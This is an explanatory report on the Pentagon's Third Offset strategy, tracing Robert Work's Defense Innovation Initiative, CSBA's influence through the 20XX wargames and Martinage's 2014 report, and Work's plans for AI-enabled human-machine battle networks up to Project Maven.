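# The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and the Pentagon's Third Offset

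## What were the Third Offset and the Defense Innovation Initiative?

The Third Offset was a US Department of Defense (Pentagon) effort from 2014 to 2017 to regain a military lead over China and Russia through new technology, new operational concepts and changes in organisation. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, led it. The Pentagon formally pursued it through the Defense Innovation Initiative, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced on 15 November 2014. In Pentagon usage, an offset strategy uses one side's advantage, usually a technical one, to cancel an opponent's advantage without having to match the opponent weapon for weapon. This one was the third because Work counted two earlier American offsets, both against the Soviet Union.

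Much of what outsiders know about the inner workings of the effort comes from *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (2021), by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. A Pentagon history office sponsored the study, which relied heavily on interviews with the people who ran the effort. It is therefore better evidence of what those people were trying to do than of how well the effort worked.

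### The problem as planners saw it in 2014

After the Cold War the United States got used to sending forces to a distant region and building them up there with little interference before fighting. By 2014 many Pentagon planners doubted that this kind of power projection would still work against China or Russia. Both countries had acquired long-range air defences and accurate long-range missiles, and China had added submarines and anti-satellite weapons. The military calls such forces anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) because they keep an opponent out of a region or limit what it can do there. Chinese air defences could by then threaten aircraft hundreds of miles from the coast. Both countries had also built battle networks, which link sensors, command posts and guided weapons so that a force can find a target and strike it quickly. Since the end of the Cold War, the United States had been nearly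 the only country able to fight this way.

The Pentagon had spent those years on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Robert Gates, the defence secretary two before Hagel, cancelled the Army's main modernisation programme in 2009 and ended work on a new stealth bomber, partly because neither helped with those wars. In early 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, the Chinese military flew a new stealth fighter, and photographs of the cockpit strengthened suspicions that its designers had used data stolen from American contractors. Admiral James Winnefeld, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told Gentile and colleagues that the US military had "stuck its head in the sand".

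The Pentagon was also short of money. In his *"Defense Innovation Days" Opening Keynote* (2014), a speech to defence firms at Newport, Rhode Island, Secretary Hagel warned that sequestration, a set of automatic spending cuts, would return in 2016 unless Congress changed the law. He added that the Pentagon could no longer count on being the main source of new technology, as it had in the 1950s and 1970s, because commercial companies now did much of the important work in robotics and computing.

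It is less clear how much of its lead the United States had lost. Work believed that China and Russia had caught up in guided munitions and accurate long-range fires. Hagel, speaking at Newport, still credited the United States with "a decisive military and technological edge" and described the danger as a future one. Gentile and colleagues say they are reporting a perception among defence planners, and they leave open whether intelligence assessments supported it. Not everyone in the government shared the planners' alarm. The Obama White House was trying to build a cooperative relationship with Beijing, and Work and others complained that, until the end of the administration, the White House would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary.

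### The two earlier offsets

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and the main allies defending Western Europe. President Eisenhower thought that tripling the American force would cripple the economy, and the allies could not or would not pay for much more. Under the New Look of 1953, his administration kept a smaller army in Europe and relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. The threat weakened as the Soviet arsenal grew. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that Work had just left, explained in *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014) that once Moscow could strike back, it was hard to believe that Washington would risk its own destruction by using nuclear weapons first over Western Europe.

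By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons and still had larger conventional forces. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973, in which some armoured units lost half their strength, suggested to American officers what a tank war in Germany might look like. A Pentagon research effort, the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, had given priority to precision weapons, on the premise that sufficiently accurate conventional weapons could do most of the jobs planners had assigned to nuclear ones. Under Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief William Perry, the Pentagon funded guided weapons, stealth aircraft, sensors and the networks to connect them. Perry told Congress in 1978 that precision weapons would help to deter war "without having to compete tank for tank, missile for missile". The Army then wrote a doctrine to fit these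 weapons, AirLand Battle, which it published in 1982. It called for coordinated precision attacks on the successive waves of a Soviet offensive, so that the later waves could not exploit the gains of the first.

Work told this history as two successes, but Gentile and colleagues are more cautious. Nobody in Eisenhower's time spoke of a "First Offset", and only a few people, including Brown, used "offset" for what came later. The Third Offset's advocates largely created the numbered series. Success is also hard to establish. The Warsaw Pact never invaded, but that would be equally true if deterrence had worked or if Moscow had never meant to attack. The second set of weapons was used in combat in 1991, when an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in six weeks with small losses. Several analysts have replied that the Iraqi army was far weaker than the opponent the Pentagon had designed those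 weapons to fight.

The accuracy of the story may not have mattered much for Work's purposes. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then the second-ranking official in US intelligence, told the RAND researchers that Work wanted to inspire people and that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped him do it. According to his aide Greg Grant, Work also learned from the 1970s that change of this size had to come from the top and aim at specific military problems.

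### From Work's arrival to Hagel's memo

Work became deputy secretary on 1 May 2014. He was a retired Marine artillery colonel who had served as under secretary of the Navy and then run CNAS. Before that he had spent most of the 2000s at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank known for arguing that new technology was transforming war. In the late 1990s CSBA and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-term military comparisons, had run wargames against an imagined opponent modelled on a rising China.

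In June Work and his aides drew up a framework for the initiative. He first used the phrase in a major public speech on 5 August (the date is from Cronk, 2014, a Pentagon news service report). The text is available as *National Defense University Convocation*, from the U.S. Department of War, the Pentagon's current name. Work told an audience of mid-career officers that guided munitions, stealth and battle networking had spread widely since 1991, and that American troops might face these weapons on arriving in a future theatre. He concluded that the country needed "a third offset strategy" and asked the students, as their first assignment, how to prepare for one.

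Hagel backed the idea at Newport on 3 September. He said he had asked Work to develop the strategy, and that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, would convene a new Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, a name taken from the 1970s. On 27 October CSBA published *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, by Robert Martinage, which proposed a force built around uncrewed, stealthy and undersea systems. The tasking memo for Kendall's programme followed two days later, according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Defense Innovation Initiative (DII)*, an official Pentagon page.

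On 15 November Hagel signed the memo that created the Defense Innovation Initiative and presented it in a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), in *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), printed the memo's six points. Hagel ordered:

- a fresh look at how the Pentagon develops managers and leaders
- the new long-range research programme, to find and field breakthrough systems
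- a revival of wargaming
- new operational concepts
- participation by more of the department, including the policy, acquisition and intelligence offices, the Joint Chiefs and the armed services
- a continuing review of business practices

None of the six points specifies a weapon to buy or a sum to spend. In the speech, Hagel was a little more specific, listing robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing as fields of special interest. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches 'Offset Strategy'* (2014) noted that he left out undersea warfare, long-range strike and hypersonic weapons, all of which officials had often mentioned in earlier discussions. Hagel expected the effect on the budget to grow with time, which the same reporter took to mean that the next budget request would show little of it. In *Press Note*, FitzGerald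 and Brimley (2014), former colleagues of Work's at CNAS who broadly supported him, thought it was still unclear whether the initiative would drive change or supply talking points.

Hagel also needed Congress. In an article later that month, *A New Era for the Defense Department* (2014), he recalled that planners in the 1970s had thought the United States could outpace the Soviet Union only if it kept its creative edge and the Pentagon kept its partnership with Congress. He was confident about the creative edge but asked for much more partnership with Congress. He wanted long-term budgets, the freedom to reduce surplus bases and retire old weapons, and an end to sequestration, which AIP reported he estimated could cost the department almost $1 trillion over ten years. By then he was nearly out of office. President Obama announced his resignation nine days after the Reagan Forum speech. The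 initiative depended less on Hagel than on his deputy, Work, because it was Work's "brainchild", according to a *Defense News* story that CNAS republished as *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014).

The two names soon became interchangeable, although Hagel had distinguished them by saying he expected the initiative to develop into a third offset strategy. Work came to regret the "Third Offset" label and told Gentile and colleagues that the official name, Defense Innovation Initiative, might have provoked less opposition inside the Pentagon. The singular "strategy" was also a problem, and in a January 2015 speech Work spoke of "offset strategies" instead. FitzGerald welcomed his recognition that A2/AD in Asia and the mix of regular and irregular threats in Europe called for different responses.

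### Five lines of effort

The framework that Work and his aides had drawn up in June had five "lines of effort". The first, strategy, was a policy recommendation to treat China and Russia as competitors and possible adversaries, and to stop planning around them as future partners. The second was operational concepts, meaning new ways for each service to fight with the technology engineers produced. Work insisted that technology alone was never the final answer.

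Innovation came third and centred on the revived research programme. Kendall's office asked companies and researchers for ideas that could make a large difference between 2025 and 2030, and for the steps needed to have them ready by then. Most of what followed is classified. This leaves a serious gap in the public record, because Work sometimes described "Third Offset" as shorthand for this programme.

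The fourth line was wargaming. In a February 2015 memo, Work complained that the Pentagon's ability to test plans and ideas this way had atrophied. He asked for games looking up to five years ahead, five to fifteen years ahead, and more than fifteen years ahead, with the Office of Net Assessment in charge of the last group. He and General Paul Selva, who succeeded Winnefeld in July 2015, also found that the services rarely shared their results. They moved some of the services' wargaming money into a central fund, and anyone who wanted a grant from it had to post preliminary findings in a common archive.

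The last line concerned secrecy. Work wanted deliberate decisions about which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal, because a weapon deters only if the opponent knows about it, but may be more useful in a war if kept secret.

Three of the five lines (concepts, research and wargaming) reappear among Hagel's six points, but the first and last do not. The memo's list leaves out the proposal that was politically hardest in 2014, to treat China as a rival.

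### The panel and the Breakfast Club

Work ran the effort through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which he led with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and O'Sullivan, who represented the intelligence agencies. The panel met quarterly, usually in the defense secretary's conference room, with 15 to 20 people attending: senior officers from the four services and the regional commands, and officials from policy, intelligence, research and acquisition. Its job was to focus them on the same military problems and connect projects that would otherwise have proceeded separately. Work also placed three demonstration projects under the panel: an effort against North Korean missiles, a joint military and intelligence center for space operations, and later Project Maven, which applied AI to drone footage.

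A more junior group, the Breakfast Club, did the preparation. Its members were lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilians of similar rank who had direct access to their chiefs. They met twice a month, on Wednesdays at 8.30 am, reportedly without breakfast or coffee. They coordinated the tasks the panel assigned, worked through drafts, helped set the next agenda and checked Work's speeches. Ylli Bajraktari, another of Work's aides, estimated that at the start a third of them believed in the Third Offset, a third came because they were ordered to, and a third were sceptics who wanted to learn more.

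The panel was less receptive. Many members had sat through earlier campaigns under names such as "Transformation" and the "Revolution in Military Affairs", and some expected to wait this one out. Christine Wormuth, who took part, compared the early meetings to being told to eat her vegetables, though she came to think the meetings were important. In March 2015 Winnefeld told the members that he knew many of them intended to drag their heels, and that this was a mistake.

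The strongest resistance came from the armed services. They measured themselves largely by capacity, the number of brigades, squadrons and ships they could field, while Work cared more about what each unit could do against a capable enemy. With budgets falling, the services feared that new technology would force them to give up units. Little of this resistance appeared in public statements. *Air Force brings ideas to Defense Innovation Initiative* (Lyle, 2015) reports that in January 2015 the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff promised to contribute research ideas to the initiative, a promise that did not commit them to any cuts.

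Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who had worked on the Navy's side of the effort, defended his service to Gentile and colleagues. The Navy accepted the need to modernise, he said, and was already working on uncrewed vessels and longer-range missiles. But it also had to maintain its existing fleet and procurement programmes, which left little money for a redesign unless it was prepared to "stop doing something". According to Grant, Work had learned from Perry's experience that a Pentagon leader could not simply order a service to drop programmes with years of commitments behind them, so he looked for small successes, and for wargames in which officers might reach his conclusions on their own.

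## How much of the initiative came from CSBA?

According to Gentile and colleagues, Work had favoured wargames since his early days at CSBA. The best argument that CSBA influenced his ideas starts with a series of games that ended just before he joined. CSBA could also have influenced the Third Offset through former staff who took senior Pentagon jobs, or through recommendations that the Pentagon adopted. The evidence for influence through ideas and former staff is fairly good, although much of the same credit could go to other institutions, while the evidence for influence through recommendations is weak.

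### The 20XX wargames

The games began outside CSBA. In 1993 Michael Vickers wrote a paper on theatre war in 2020 for the Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall led from 1973 to 2015. The office turned the paper into a table-top game the next year and into full seminar games in late 1995, with help from the contractor SAIC. CSBA joined in late 1996 as SAIC's subcontractor, according to *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series* (Vickers and Martinage, 2001). By December 2000 the series had included nine major games and six workshops.

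"20XX" stood for an unspecified year, roughly 2025 to 2030. The China-like opponent, the "large peer competitor", was an expansionist autocracy with a strong economy. It had already absorbed Taiwan. In one scenario it invaded an independent Siberia for oil and gas, and in others it entered Kazakhstan or intervened in an Indonesian civil war. The designers chose these wars more for the military problems they raised than for their political plausibility. Teams of eight to twelve, mostly majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, played three or four moves over as many days.

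The American side's central problem was area denial. The competitor had linked satellites, long-range radar, drones and submarines to stealthy cruise missiles with ranges of up to 4,000 kilometres. It could sink most non-stealthy ships within a few thousand kilometres of its coast and hit nearby airfields with waves of missiles. The Americans therefore fought with stealthy intercontinental bombers, long-range uncrewed combat aircraft and submarines carrying several hundred missiles each. Attack submarines could also tow uncrewed "strike modules" and leave them underwater for up to a year. On land, only one in four of the main combat vehicles had a crew.

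Vickers and Martinage concluded that ground troops who gave away their position had to hide again before distant weapons could reach them, so they had a "time flank" to protect as well as physical ones. They also concluded that taking territory was much easier than holding it, because stationary troops made good targets. Their list of changes to the actual American force included B-2 bombers, uncrewed combat aircraft, stealthy high-altitude drones, missile submarines, undersea strike modules and long-range underwater drones. Much of this list reappeared in CSBA's 2014 report.

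The games could not test whether war would develop this way. Players received a finished description of the future, along with suggested concepts for fighting in it. The designers also held three assumptions fixed: nuclear weapons would limit wars between great powers, attack would generally beat defence, and stealth would keep working despite better sensors. Vickers and Martinage thought these assumptions probable but accepted that they might be wrong. They found that the unfamiliar setting seemed to make players more inventive, perhaps because officers could no longer fall back on existing doctrine.

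The games show that people around CSBA and Marshall's office had framed the China problem in much the same way well over a decade before Work's initiative, but not that Work needed CSBA to learn of it. Vickers and Martinage described the games' main challenges as essentially identical to those in the Pentagon's 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, its periodic review of strategy and forces, so the ideas were already official by then.

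CSBA is still active. In July 2026, CSBA (2026) announced that Phil Davidson, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, would chair its board and that Thomas Mahnken would continue as president. CSBA says it aims to "drive change in concepts, force structure, and resources". By contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities.

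### Work and the people around him

Work joined CSBA after retiring from the Marines in 2001, first as a senior fellow and later as vice president for strategic studies. The games had ended by then, but he learned about them there, and the job brought him into a circle that included Marshall and Andrew Krepinevich, CSBA's president.

Work's clearest contribution in these years concerned drones on aircraft carriers. With Thomas Ehrhard he wrote *The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program* (2007) and *Range, Persistence, Stealth, and Networking* (2008), whose subtitle called it "the case for" such an aircraft. The 20XX game designers had already given the American side long-range stealthy drones that flew from carriers, and Vickers and Martinage had cited Ehrhard's doctoral thesis on the history of military drones. This is about the most direct link in the record between the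 games and Work's own writing. He carried the interest into government, telling senators at his 2009 confirmation hearing for under secretary of the Navy that the country was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies".

The next step came from a different think tank, CNAS, which Work left the Navy to run in 2013. In January 2014, he and his colleague Shawn Brimley published *20YY*, a study of robotic warfare. Work and Brimley (2014) predicted that uncrewed and autonomous systems would take central roles in combat, for the United States and its adversaries alike. They also warned that guided weapons and battle networks would soon be widespread, and noted that civilian companies were driving many of the important technologies, which other countries might exploit faster than the slow-moving Pentagon could. Gentile and colleagues consider the closing section a summary of the Third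 Offset in many ways, and they take the study's title as a sign of continuity with 20XX.

The study's title suggests a link to CSBA, but CNAS has at least as good a claim to it. CNAS (2014) presented it as the first report of its own multiyear initiative. Brimley had come from the Obama White House, where he was director of strategic planning on the National Security Council staff. Work later said his own time at CNAS had given him room to think away from the Pentagon.

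Other people followed similar paths. Vickers, who was the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence by 2014, attended some of the meetings and dinners at which Work tested his early ideas. Robert Martinage left CSBA for the Pentagon in 2009, served under Work as deputy under secretary of the Navy, and was back at CSBA by autumn 2014. While in government he led a two-year, Pentagon-wide effort to plan investment in long-range strike, so he returned to CSBA knowing the Pentagon's recent thinking on the subject of his next report.

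### Martinage's October 2014 report

Hagel and Work had asked for a new offset strategy without saying much about what it should contain. *Toward a New Offset Strategy* (Martinage 2014) offered one version, which Martinage called a springboard for discussion. He identified four operational problems. Missiles increasingly threatened ports and airfields near a likely war. Large surface ships, including carriers, were becoming easier to find and hit far from an enemy's coast. Modern air defences endangered aircraft without stealth, and satellites were no longer safe from attack.

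These weaknesses could also make a crisis more dangerous. If American forces rushed to vulnerable bases, an opponent would have a strong reason to strike them before they were ready. Martinage thought it impractical to add more of the same forces or to try to shoot down every missile, since interceptors usually cost much more than the missiles they stop.

Martinage's best-known illustration concerns refuelling. American fighters attacking a target on the Chinese coast would need to refuel in the air on the way, from tankers that are large and easy to shoot down. Chinese interceptors could fly out 600 to 900 nautical miles (about 1,100 to 1,700 kilometres), fight and return without refuelling, and their air-to-air missiles would reach further still. He concluded that the tankers might have to stay as much as 750 to 1,000 nautical miles away.

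A fighter that refuelled there would have to reach its target and get back to a tanker on one load of fuel. The Navy's F-35C has a combat radius of a little over 600 nautical miles, so it would fall roughly 100 miles short at the lower distance and more than 300 short at the higher one. Martinage found that no current American fighter, including the F-22 and the other two versions of the F-35, could carry out offensive strikes under these conditions.

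The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on nobody finding a way to protect the tankers. Martinage recognised this, writing that future strike aircraft would need either much longer range or "a new concept for defending the tanker". Fighters could also release long-range missiles well before reaching the target. The example is good evidence that depending on tankers is a serious weakness, but weaker evidence that drones should replace fighters.

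Martinage wanted to build on areas where he thought the United States had a lasting lead: uncrewed systems and automation, long-range and stealthy aircraft, undersea warfare, and the engineering of very complex systems. Together they would form a "global surveillance and strike network" of aircraft, submarines, drones and undersea weapons. The network would need few nearby bases, keep working if satellites failed, and could threaten an attacker within hours in several parts of the world at once. A battle management system would combine the sensor data, look for patterns in enemy behaviour and assign weapons to targets. He expected this system to become more automated, which would free senior officers to think about the wider campaign. Even with steady funding, the network would not begin to operate before the mid-2020s.

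The network was meant to change how the United States deterred attacks. The existing approach relied on threatening to reverse aggression after it had happened. Martinage preferred deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack will fail. This requires forces that can disrupt the attack in its opening phase. He paired it with deterrence by punishment, the threat to destroy things the opponent values, wherever they are and however well defended.

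In Small Wars Journal's *The Third Offset Strategy in Historical Context* (2015), an interviewer asked Martinage whether an opponent would have more reason to strike first if the United States could threaten missiles and air defences on the opponent's own territory. Martinage replied that the situation was already unstable because American bases, ships and satellites were such tempting targets, and that making them less vulnerable would help. This is a reasonable answer about American forces, but it does not address the fear that China might feel for its own.

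### What he wanted to buy, and what the Pentagon bought

Martinage proposed a long list of purchases and was unusually specific about how to pay for them. He suggested fewer F-35s of all types, at least one fewer aircraft carrier, fewer destroyers and Army brigades, and canceling the Marines' new amphibious combat vehicle. In the *Air Force Magazine* column *Aperture*, Tirpak (2014) predicted "radical changes for all the services" if this became the official blueprint. Five of the proposals are easy to check.

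| Martinage's proposal | Position in 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the new long-range bomber and buy more than the planned 80 to 100 | The Air Force already had a programme | Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2015. The aircraft, now the B-21, first flew in 2023, and the Air Force planned to buy at least 100 |
| Build a stealthy strike drone for carriers | The Navy was planning a less ambitious surveillance and strike drone | In 2016 the Pentagon turned that project into a refuelling drone, later the MQ-25 |
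| Fully fund the Virginia Payload Module, an extra hull section with missile tubes for attack submarines | The Navy already planned to add it | The Navy ordered its first submarines with the module in 2019 |
| Speed up the electromagnetic railgun, as a cheap defence against missiles | The Navy was developing one | The Navy stopped funding it in 2021, though a battleship design announced in December 2025 includes one |
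| Buy fewer F-35s and perhaps cancel the carrier version, the F-35C | The Pentagon was buying all three versions | The Navy kept the F-35C and first deployed it on a carrier in 2021 |

The bomber and the payload module are the clearest matches, but they are weak evidence of CSBA's influence because both plans were older than the report. The Navy also had its own good reason to want the module. In the slides for his report, Martinage calculated that by 2028 the submarine fleet would have only 38% of its 2014 payload capacity. He described the module, which would raise each submarine's load from 12 missiles to 40, as the Navy's existing answer to that shortage.

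The proposed carrier strike drone is a more useful test. Work had argued for one in 2007 and 2008, the Navy had a project that could have led to it, and Martinage proposed paying for it with money meant for the F-35C, for the planned successor to the Super Hornet fighter, or for both. Yet the Pentagon chose a tanker drone instead while Work was deputy secretary. The tanker addresses the range problem by refueling fighters far from the ship, but it leaves the strike mission to the crewed aircraft that Martinage wanted to cut. Since a proposal with this much support failed, the report as a whole probably did not serve as the Pentagon's plan.

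The Pentagon generally continued with what it was already building and kept what Martinage wanted to drop. He had noticed himself that, of the five parts of his network that seemed useful for the most missions, three were not in development: the carrier drone, a land-based equivalent and the towed undersea modules. Classified programmes may have been closer to his ideas than the publicly known ones.

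### Which way the influence ran

The timing makes it unlikely that the report gave Work his main ideas. He and his aides had drawn up their framework in June 2014, four months before the report appeared. Martinage opened the report with Hagel's September speech and Work's August speech. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that CSBA had commissioned the study at least partly in response to Hagel. The report came out less than eight weeks after Hagel's speech, which suggests that Martinage drew largely on his earlier work at CSBA and in the Pentagon.

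The influence may have run the other way. Pentagon officials suggested to Tirpak that Work had "strongly influenced the analysis". This is only modest evidence, because Tirpak did not name the officials or explain how Work had done it, but it fits with Martinage having recently served under Work. Martinage also thanked Ehrhard, Work's old co-author, for reviewing the draft, though he took sole responsibility for the findings.

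CSBA tried to get the report noticed. On 8 December 2014, Krepinevich moderated a discussion between Martinage and two members of Congress, Randy Forbes and Derek Kilmer, according to CSBA's *Toward a Third Offset Strategy* (2014). But Gentile and colleagues cite the report only in a footnote about the offset of the 1970s, which would be surprising if the report had guided the initiative. This isn't conclusive, because their history relies heavily on the memories of officials, who may not remember or mention what they read. Still, a claim of strong influence needs other evidence, and the public sources contain none.

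Work got the word "offset", and the history behind it, from Paul Kaminski. Kaminski had been William Perry's special assistant in the 1970s and played a leading part in developing stealth aircraft. In a talk posted on YouTube on 22 January 2014, he told the story of the two earlier offsets, though he did not number them. Work watched the video, spoke to Kaminski and found in the story what he called the narrative "hook" for ideas he already had.

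Other officials had reached the same view of China on their own. As deputy defense secretary in 2012, Ashton Carter set up the Strategic Capabilities Office to counter new Chinese weapons quickly, mostly by adapting what the Pentagon already owned. One of its successes was turning the SM-6, an air-defense missile, into a weapon against ships. In 2014 Martinage recommended adapting missiles of the same family for new targets, but Carter's office had already been doing similar work for two years. Admiral Winnefeld was pressing the Pentagon to take Chinese capabilities seriously before Work returned, and the Pacific Command was complaining that it lacked the basic tools for a war with China.

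Marshall is the hardest person to place because he is part of both the case for CSBA's influence and the alternative explanations. His office sponsored the 20XX games, but he had also helped shape the strategy of the 1970s. In a 1972 RAND report he argued that the United States should choose forms of competition that would "induce Soviet costs to rise", and Martinage's 2014 report includes a table of the costs that each proposed weapon would impose on an adversary. When Work learned that the White House meant to nominate him as deputy secretary, he met with Perry, Kaminski and Marshall, who confirmed his fear that the United States would soon lose its technological lead. Work could have learned Marshall's way of thinking at CSBA, but by 2014 he was also hearing it directly from Marshall.

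## What did Robert Work want AI and human-machine teaming to do?

Work wanted to put artificial intelligence into battle networks to counter the shrinking American lead. He explained the idea most fully in a December 2015 speech at CNAS, available as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015).

Work argued that if both sides have guided weapons and the networks to direct them, each can hit most of what it can find, so the advantage goes to the side that understands the situation and acts first. He pointed to eastern Ukraine, where Russian units were combining small drones, sensors and artillery. Ukrainian commanders had told the Pentagon that they came under concentrated shelling within minutes of using their radios.

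The network also becomes a target. Work told Gentile and colleagues that China and Russia had shifted from trying to destroy individual weapons to "battling the network", which includes jamming and cyberattack.

Human staffs are too slow for parts of this contest. In the past, an American aircrew that met an unfamiliar enemy signal had to bring the problem home to specialists, who might produce a response much later. Work wanted software that could find a response during the mission. Similar help throughout the network would let commanders see more, decide sooner and strike more selectively. An opponent who expected this might conclude that an attack would fail. By September 2016 he was calling the goal "collaborative human-machine battle networks", according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016).

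Work called all this a hypothesis and wanted to test it with wargames and demonstrations. His main evidence was that several reviews, including the new long-range research programme, had reached similar conclusions. The Pentagon had commissioned those reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be.

### The five building blocks

Work divided the technology into five parts.

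| Building block | What it meant | Work's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | Software that finds patterns in data, for jobs too large or too fast for people | Early warning of covert moves like Russia's use of unmarked troops; countering a new enemy signal in mid-mission |
| Human-machine collaboration | Machines that help people make better decisions | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which turns data from all around the aircraft into one display |
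| Assisted human operations | Equipment that helps a person do a physical task | Lane-departure warnings in cars; wearable electronics and perhaps exoskeletons for infantry |
| Human-machine combat teaming | Crewed and uncrewed systems that carry out a mission together | The Army's Apache helicopter with the Gray Eagle drone; the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone |
| Networked semi-autonomous weapons | Weapons that share data and keep working under jamming and cyberattack | The Small Diameter Bomb, which the Pentagon was adapting to work without GPS |

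Work distinguished assisted operations from "enhanced" ones, which would alter the human body or mind. He believed America's adversaries were already pursuing enhancement, which frightened him, but he thought the United States needed a much broader debate before doing the same.

Work's favourite illustration of human-machine collaboration came from chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Work thought a 2005 tournament mattered more, because two amateurs with three personal computers won it against a strong field. Chess players call such a partnership a "centaur" (Freedberg, 2015). The human supplies the strategy and the computer does the tactical calculation. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, so the tournament is poor evidence that a mixed team will always beat a machine. People may stay useful for longer in war,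 which is far less orderly than chess.

Work also gave an example of the parts operating together, in which the United States fires seven missiles at a group of enemy ships. One flies high, tracks how the ships defend themselves and detects something that is not in its library of known defences. It reports this over the network, and a learning system suggests a response. The mission commander decides what to change, and the next seven missiles receive new software before launch.

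The missile has to communicate over a network that the enemy is trying to break. Work admitted that there was "a lot of skepticism" within the Pentagon about whether anyone could perfect and protect such a network. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, recalls that the Army's main modernisation programme, which Gates cancelled in 2009, had also depended on a battlefield network. A 2008 review found that keeping that network stable was still an unsolved technical problem.

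### Human control over lethal force

Work told the CNAS audience that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force". He made an exception for defence against attacks too fast for a person to handle. His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that calculates where incoming rockets will land and ignores those that will fall on empty ground. He thought cyber defence would need the same exception. Both examples are compatible with his rule because the machine stops rockets or hostile code rather than choosing people to kill.

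Work was less clear about how much control people would keep over offensive weapons. He wanted one commander to direct a whole swarm of drones, but did not say whether that person would have to approve each target or could approve the attack once and leave the rest to the swarm. He also called the weapons in his last building block "semi-autonomous" when he introduced them and "autonomous" when he summed up.

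If the faster side wins, as his theory also holds, every pause the rule requires for human approval is a disadvantage, and an opponent could gain by skipping it. Work expected authoritarian governments to do so because they distrust their own people. He said the Soviet Union had planned a fully automated strike system and Russia's top general now expected fully robotic units. Work also hypothesized that American troops, used to technology and to acting on their own initiative, would do better with machines than an opponent's machines would do alone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he was still insisting the following September that the aim was to speed up human control, not replace it.

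### What the Pentagon asked for

In February 2016 the Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in fiscal 2017, as part of a planned $18 billion over five years. An official gave Defense News (2016) a breakdown of the five-year plan:

- $3 billion for human-machine collaboration and teaming
- $3 billion for countering A2/AD
- $3 billion for submarines and undersea warfare
- $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic warfare
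- $500 million for guided munitions
- $500 million for wargaming and for testing operational concepts

These items add up to only $11.7 billion. Inside Defense reported that more than $6 billion of the capabilities were classified, which probably explains the gap. The official gave no separate fiscal 2017 figure for human-machine work, but $3 billion over five years averages $600 million a year.

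The idea at the centre of Work's speeches accounted for about a sixth of the planned money, although some of the classified and cyber spending may also have involved AI. The totals are uncertain. Mike McCord, the Pentagon's comptroller, said the budget system had no tag to mark a programme as a Third Offset idea. *Defense News* first reported the fiscal 2017 figure as $35 million, but an official later explained that this covered only science and technology.

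### The Defense Science Board's study

Gentile and colleagues write that the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, "indelibly shaped" Work's thinking with a study of autonomy. They date this influence to between June and November 2014, which cannot be right, because the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the study only in November 2014, the month Hagel launched the initiative. The panel gathered information until August 2015, and the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) came out the following June. The covering memo calls it the "2014 Summer Study", which may explain the mistake.

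The study could still have influenced the December 2015 speech. Work cited the study members' belief that AI had reached an inflection point, though he conceded that they could not prove it scientifically. One member, Paul Kaminski, had given Work the word "offset".

The Board defined autonomy as delegating a decision to a system that may act within set limits. An autonomous system must be able to work out and choose between different ways of reaching a goal, while a machine that only follows fixed rules is automated. By this standard the Pentagon had made little progress, because people were still operating the vast majority of its uncrewed vehicles by remote control.

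The Board's study of air campaign planning illustrates what Work meant by speed. For a large operation, as many as 40 to 50 people took 12 hours to produce the master plan for a day's attacks, and they had to finish 24 hours before the attacks began. An enemy could start one operation as a decoy, then switch to another when it was too late for the Americans to adapt. The Board wanted software that could produce a new plan within an hour of planners identifying the targets, at an estimated cost of $25 million a year. It added that better software would not be enough without changes to staffing and workflow.

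Trust was the Board's main concern. Operators had to be able to tell whether a system was working reliably and within its competence, and to step in if it was not. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* pointed out that the Board did not look closely at catastrophic failures.

The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the study made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations. However, the Board came very close by proposing that the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, experiment with a minefield of "autonomous lethal" underwater drones. Radio works poorly underwater, so a person could not easily authorize their attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the rule Work had announced six months earlier.

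### Project Maven

Work's best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice was Project Maven, which he set up less than three months before he left office. In his memo of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, he complained that the Pentagon had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and said it needed to move much faster. Maven was one of the demonstration projects under Work's senior panel, and it began with drone video from the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that the military was collecting more of this video than its analysts could watch.

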